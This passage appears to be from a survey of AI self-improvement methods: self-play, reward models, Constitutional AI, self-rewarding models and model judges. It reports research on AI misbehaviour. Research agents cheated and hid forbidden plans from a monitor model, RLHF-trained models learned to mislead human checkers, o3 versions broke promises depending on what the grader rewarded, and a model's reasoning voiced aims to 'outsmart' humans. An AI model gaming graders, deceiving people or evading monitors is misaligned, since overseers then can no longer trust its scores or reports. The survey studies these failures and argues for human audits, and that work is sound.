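| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 26.3% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4% | 29.3% |
| R-Zero with an untrained proposer | 45.0% | 28.5% |
| R-Zero | 49.9% | 31.1% |
| Human-labelled problems | 50.6% | 32.1% |
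| R-Zero's problems and human-labelled ones | 51.0% | 33.1% |

Training with R-Zero gave scores within about a point of those from training on human-labelled problems. R-Zero also beat Absolute Zero, but it trained on mathematics problems and Absolute Zero on programming problems. On Qwen3-8B, its lead was only 1.0 point in mathematics and 0.1 in general reasoning.

Training the proposer sometimes adds little. With the ordinary Qwen model, Absolute Zero still reached 45.4% overall when only the solver's attempts counted in training, compared with 46.8% for the full method. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison with the Coder model. When the proposer was trained too, the programming average rose from 55.0% to 56.9%, while the mathematics average went from 48.0% to 47.7%. For R-Zero, training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the mathematics gain on the 4-billion-weight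 model and about a third on the larger one. Much of the benefit of self-play therefore seems to come from practising on self-made problems, and less from learning to set better ones.

### R-Zero's answers get worse

Huang and colleagues used two stronger models to estimate how many of R-Zero's majority answers were right. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-weight model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
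|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Correct according to Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Solver's average in mathematics | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini differ in level, and either may be wrong for hard problems, but both fall steeply. One reason is that the problems became harder. The first-round solver got 59% of first-round problems right but only 47% of third-round problems.

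According to the project page for *R-Zero*, Qwen3-8B gained 5.5 points in mathematics over three rounds, 4.2 of them in the first.

Every model that Huang and colleagues followed eventually got worse with more rounds, the smaller ones sooner. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because the 0.6-billion-weight model began to get worse when about 71% of its majority answers were still right, while the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse also contributes, and He and colleagues group R-Zero with the majority-vote methods whose scores rise and then fall.

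R-Zero also worked better with two separate models, one to set the problems and one to solve them. When one model did both, its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of the answers it chose by majority vote were right. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets the answers by running Python code.

### Which tasks enter training

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two uses of an outside check in self-play, filtering the tasks that enter the training set and rewarding answers. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs. When the task filter was on, a program entered training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward was based either on Python's output or on agreement among its own 16 answers.

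They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs each return a single whole number. The table shows final accuracy. Ranges cover runs with different rewards for the proposer.

| Filter | Source of the solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
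| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, basing the reward on agreement worked almost as well as basing it on the true output. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver's answers became nearly unanimous and nearly always wrong within about 200 steps. When it was based on the true output, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output depended on incidental details such as the order in which Python stores items, so the solver had no stable answer to learn. The artificial language has no such programs, and basing the reward on the true output there kept accuracy near its starting level.

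When the filter let through just 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 16 to 44 points. Accuracy on separate test questions didn't fall much until the filter let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only the test score would have missed the early warning.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more for stability than the choice of reward. But their filter depends on Python, so even the stable runs with agreement rewards received external feedback about every task. R-Zero has no comparable filter because it selects problems by agreement alone. Even well-posed problems may not keep longer runs stable, since He and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse on problems with known answers.

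### Repetitive problems

A proposer can also settle on a few kinds of problem that reliably earn a reward. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes this pattern, in which the problems keep changing in wording but follow a small set of templates.

R-Zero's penalty for repetition helps with this, but only partly. Removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two gaps in such penalties. They compare problems only within one batch, so the proposer can return to an old type in a later round. They also compare wording, so they miss problems that repeat a skill in different words. "In how many orders can five books stand on a shelf?" and "How many ways can five runners finish a race?" share few words, but both answers are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

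Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Absolute Zero shows the proposer earlier tasks. Without them, its overall score fell from 46.8% to 43.8%. Extra rewards for variety made no significant difference.
- *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) limits how many optimisation problems can share the same structure, such as the number of variables and constraints.
- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the training set.
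- SPICE, which *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) discusses, has the model base its questions on passages from a collection of documents.

The last two bring in material from outside the model, as does *CompassPlay*, which uses only 32 human-written mathematics problems and their solutions. It calculates how training on a proposed programming task would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer when that change resembles the one from training on the 32 solutions. Compared with Absolute Zero's reward, this reward raised the average score by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. The mathematics result is uncertain because the scores varied by about three points between runs.

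Some systems stop improving sooner than others. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) improved little or not at all after the second round, but the image-reading model in *MM-Zero* (2026) was still improving in the fifth. *MM-Zero* creates its images by running code, so part of its loop has an outside check.

### Self-play with a proof checker

*CompassPlay* also includes an experiment in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses for its proofs. The solver tried to prove 3,323 theorems. Whenever it succeeded, a separate proposer read the theorem and wrote a related one for the solver to practise on, and Lean checked every proof.

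The proposer's reward was

r = cos(g_new, g_old),

where g_new and g_old are the gradients for the new theorem's proof and the original's, meaning the directions in which training on each would move the solver's weights. The aim was to favour theorems that exercise similar skills. But the easiest way to match the original's gradient is to copy the original. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Lean could not prevent this, because the copies had valid proofs.

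The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much the wording of the two theorems overlaps. An exact copy has a J of 1, so it gets no reward. This reduced the copying, and the system needed 40% less computing time to prove as many target theorems as a system with a difficulty reward had proved in 150 iterations. The researchers ran each method only once. With the difficulty reward alone, copying had fallen below 1% by iteration 40, probably because a copy of a theorem that the solver can already prove gets little difficulty reward.

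### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both claim to use "zero data". Chen and colleagues define this as starting from only a base model, so pretraining data doesn't count. The Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen more code in pretraining, began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead after the same self-play. Larger models also gained more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. These differences suggest that self-play depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

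People also make many of the choices in these systems. For Absolute Zero, they chose Python, the three kinds of task and the list of forbidden modules, and their prompt suggests techniques such as recursion and dynamic programming. R-Zero's prompt lists fields of mathematics and asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. R-Zero's main results come from the end of the third round, just before the 4-billion-weight model got worse, and finding that point requires a benchmark with known answers.

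Absolute Zero's prompt also partly explains some worrying text that Zhao and colleagues found in the reasoning of their Llama-3.1-8B model. While planning a task, the model wrote that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The prompt had asked for a puzzle that would be hard for a test subject, so the model was partly restating its assignment, though in disturbing terms. The researchers saw several such cases, each of which they call an "uh-oh moment", and recommend human oversight. A few sentences in puzzle proposals are weak evidence of a harmful goal, but they show that checking programs and answers does not limit what the model writes in its reasoning.

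Some gains extend to tasks outside the checker's domain. Absolute Zero's Coder model was trained only on programs, yet it improved by 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on human-collected programming problems. Four of those six started from versions that were already better at mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same Coder model and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than with Absolute Zero. Part of Absolute Zero's gain may come from stating answers more clearly, as seemed to happen with TTRL.

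The evidence for R-Zero is less clear. On MMLU-Pro, the test of academic subjects, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 55.5% after practising mathematics. But the paper gives the model's starting score as 50.6% in one table and 37.4% in another, so the gain could be about 5 points or about 18.

All these benchmarks have definite answers, and Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains two of the difficulties. Without an outside check, proposers tend to write tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. The system also needs a success rate to tell whether a task is too easy or too hard for the solver.

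## Can a model's judgement replace human feedback?

No program can decide whether advice is helpful, an essay is well written or a research idea deserves six months of work. For tasks like these, developers have mostly trained models on people's opinions. These are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have increasingly used models as judges.

Self-improving programs depended on people even before language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

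### Human comparisons

People find it hard to give answers consistent scores, but easier to say which of two answers is better. A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is a language model adapted to produce a single number, r(x, y), for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Its training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

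Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice a person made. If the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

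Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, although the new model had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Tayal and colleagues credit this to richer supervision. But the contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so a model that perfectly matched one person's preferences would still often go against another's.

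A reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, and some of those scores will be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts and optimised some of them much more strongly than others for high reward-model scores. People liked the summaries better after moderate optimisation but liked them less after stronger optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

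### Written comments

A comparison records that B is better than A but not why. B might be more accurate, or just shorter. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of a person's comment they keep, from methods that train on the full text to those that reduce it to one number.

A model can be trained on the full text of a person's feedback. The person comments on a draft, a model rewrites the draft to follow the comment, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the rewritten answer from the prompt alone. Scheurer and colleagues found in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) that about 100 comments were enough to bring GPT-3's summaries roughly to human level.

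*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to programs. Comments from people raised a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MBPP programming benchmark by 10 percentage points, more than training on repairs that people had written did. This may be because the model's own rewrites were closer to the way it usually programs. Writing a comment takes longer than recording a preference, but far fewer comments may be needed.

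### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced them for harmlessness. They started with a model that tried to help with almost any request, including harmful ones.

1. The model answers a harmful request. It then criticises its answer according to a written principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and rewrites it. This happens several times with different principles.
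2. Fine-tuning trains a model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
3. The new model writes two answers to each harmful request. A judge model reads both along with a principle, and its probabilities for the two answers become the label. If it gives A 80%, the label is 0.8 rather than a simple win for A.
4. A reward model learns from these labels and from the human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning trains the model on its scores.

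In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi network. The first answer recommended an app. The critique was that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the rewritten answer advised against it and mentioned the legal risk.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models rated this one less harmful than a model trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections instead of avoiding the subject. Kamoi and colleagues criticised the revision stage because nobody had told the model to be harmless in its first draft. That criticism doesn't affect this result, because neither finished model was given the principles when it answered.

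The method could still go wrong with too much training. Some overtrained models answered most harmful requests with stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model evidently scored such phrases higher than a reader would.

Besides writing 16 principles, people wrote about 42,000 of the harmful requests and made about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness. The judge model supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness.

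### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also handed over the judging of helpfulness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of human-written conversations and about 1,600 examples of how to grade an answer, chosen to agree with human rankings. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts, using human-written ones as examples.
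2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five several times, using a written rubric, and the software averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, and training makes the model favour the better one. If all four grades are equal, the system drops the prompt.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

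L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one, π the model in training, π_ref the model at the start of the round, and β a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the other, relative to the starting model.

| | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Length of answers, relative to the start | Agreement of its grades with human rankings |
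|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but this probably overstates the improvement. GPT-4 chose the winners, and models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers. The answers had more than doubled in length. The last column is better evidence because people provided the rankings, and it rose by only three points. The gains were mostly in areas such as writing, with little improvement in mathematics and reasoning.

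The three approaches leave different jobs to people:

| | Human comparisons | Constitutional AI | Self-Rewarding Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard | Contractors' choices | Written principles, and people's choices for helpfulness | A written rubric and graded examples |
| Comparing answers during training | People, then a reward model | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | The model itself |
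| Prompts | People | People and a model | A model, from human examples |
| Judging the result | People | People | Mostly GPT-4 |

### How reliable is a model as a judge?

On everyday questions, models can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human choices 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This strongly supports using models to compare chatbots.

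A model judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't fully justify training on its verdicts. Training reinforces answers that score well, including those the judge overrates, much as it reinforces answers that exploit loopholes in a faulty test. The answers that training comes to favour can therefore be the ones the judge gets wrong.

One known mistake is self-preference, where a model rates its own text above text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied this with news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned weaker models to recognise their own writing, self-preference grew along with recognition, which suggests that recognition may cause part of the bias.

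Self-preference clearly distorts comparisons between different models. Its effect on self-rewarding training is less obvious, since all the answers come from one model. But a model biased toward its own style may still pick the most typical of its four answers, and training would then reinforce that style without improving the answers.

Bias can also build up when a model repeatedly revises its text. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) compared the scores six models gave their own work with separate measures of quality, on tasks including translation. Revision made the text more fluent and easier to understand, but the models' scores increasingly overstated its quality. Larger models were less biased, and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

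Jane Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one copy of a model edit essays and another copy score them and comment. The scores rose over the rounds while human ratings stayed level or fell, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that the essays were steadily improving. No training took place, so the gap arose purely because the editor kept responding to the judge's comments. Its size depended on the model and on whether the two copies saw the same conversation.

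### Can models judge research ideas?

Research proposals are harder to judge than chat answers because nobody knows how a project would turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measures how well models predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments. One was to test whether an AI agent could attack its monitoring system more easily by observing details such as response times. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

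Without this filtering, the human judgements were an unreliable standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion, and to an estimated 77% on the final pairs.

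The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. It was the only model that clearly improved with more reasoning, up from 48% at the lowest setting. All the other models scored within the range that chance could explain. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the evidence that Fable 5 falls short of the researchers is stronger than the evidence that it beats guessing.

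Much of the difficulty came from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. The models had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but they often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about 23% of the 18 same-question pairs, if both figures come from the same procedure. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

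Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A strong general model can therefore be poor at predicting what these researchers would choose.

The researchers' choices may not have been right. The schedule gave each of them about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also can't reward a model for spotting a good project that the researchers undervalued.

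### Research with a measurable result

AI agents did much better when they could test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

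The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and still worked on larger models.

For seven of the ten problems, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. That might not have happened if the researchers had been able to try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say this isn't a direct comparison.

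The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done no better than chance on *TASTE*. They didn't need to predict which ideas were good, because they could test them on the benchmarks. If one idea in 50 works very well, 150 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. A model that has to choose a project without testing it has no benchmark results to guide it.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a case between these two. Models received a research problem, designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. On eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). So models can show good judgement about experiments when they can use the results to correct their mistakes. However, they were given the problem, as were the agents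 that reduced bad behaviour.

Chen, Wang and Qu argue that a better check would solve only part of the problem of choosing research directions, because somebody still has to decide what is worth measuring. In the work on bad behaviour, people chose the ten problems and the benchmarks. If nobody has thought to measure a failure, the agents have no score to improve.

Measured scores can also mislead about how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its own capabilities index.

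### The case for leaving people out

The clearest argument for replacing people is cost. An agent in the study of bad behaviour cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training hardware, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. *TASTE* produced 92 usable pairs from about 90 hours of researchers' time, judging by its published schedule.

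People may also fail to keep up as models produce longer and more difficult work, and they can be fooled. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to check the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. A model can therefore learn to please its grader even when the graders are people.

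### Shared blind spots

A model that judges its own work may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make, as it does when reviewing its own reasoning. A person can notice something the model wouldn't check for, either when writing or when judging.

The same weakness affects the supervision of AI agents that do research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating by agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight cases, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the model that approved its code. No confirmed case became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating that the monitor failed to recognise. The agents also did not try hard to hide their cheating, and it would be harder to detect if they did.

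### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn high rewards because it wants to do what its developers intended or because it does whatever its grader will accept. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them, and defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

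They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader favoured one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership favoured another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a test and act accordingly. They then gave both copies the same tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, defines the result as

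grader gap = rate_f(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − rate_f(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f),

where rate_f is how often the model shows behaviour *f*. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −100. Because both copies read equally about both styles, the gap can't come simply from having the style in mind.

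The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often on programming style. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not finish the task without the tool.

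| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a developer who ran only that test would have thought the model was honest. The documents in that condition described a leadership that wanted the task finished, and the late version kept its promise against its developers' stated wishes, apparently because it expected honesty to be rewarded.

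Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been taught to cheat on tests. The cheating version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They also trained models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

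The o3 versions were never released, the trend varied between tasks, and the results don't show how a finished model with safety training would behave. The grader in the documents was automated, like those used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the experiment doesn't compare human with model judges. A judge that is a copy of the model might be easier for the model to predict, but the experiment didn't test this.

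Current products show some signs of similar behaviour. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and not a measurement.

### Consequences for oversight

If a model tracks what its grader rewards, a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Training against bad behaviour may teach the model only what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning and models learn more about how developers test them. They recommend checking for the problem during training, by testing saved versions of the model, as well as after release.

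Most systems still give people some role. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish systems in which a person reviews every change from those in which an automatic signal guides the changes and people audit the results. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the second kind. Few systems change themselves without any human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own standard of what counts as better.

An audit needs information that the automatic signal lacks. In the essay experiment, human ratings revealed the problem because the editing model had never received them. A developer who trains on a model's verdicts can check for the same problem by having people rate a small sample after each round and keeping those ratings out of training. If the model's scores keep rising while the human ratings level off, further rounds are probably teaching the model to get higher scores without producing better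 work.
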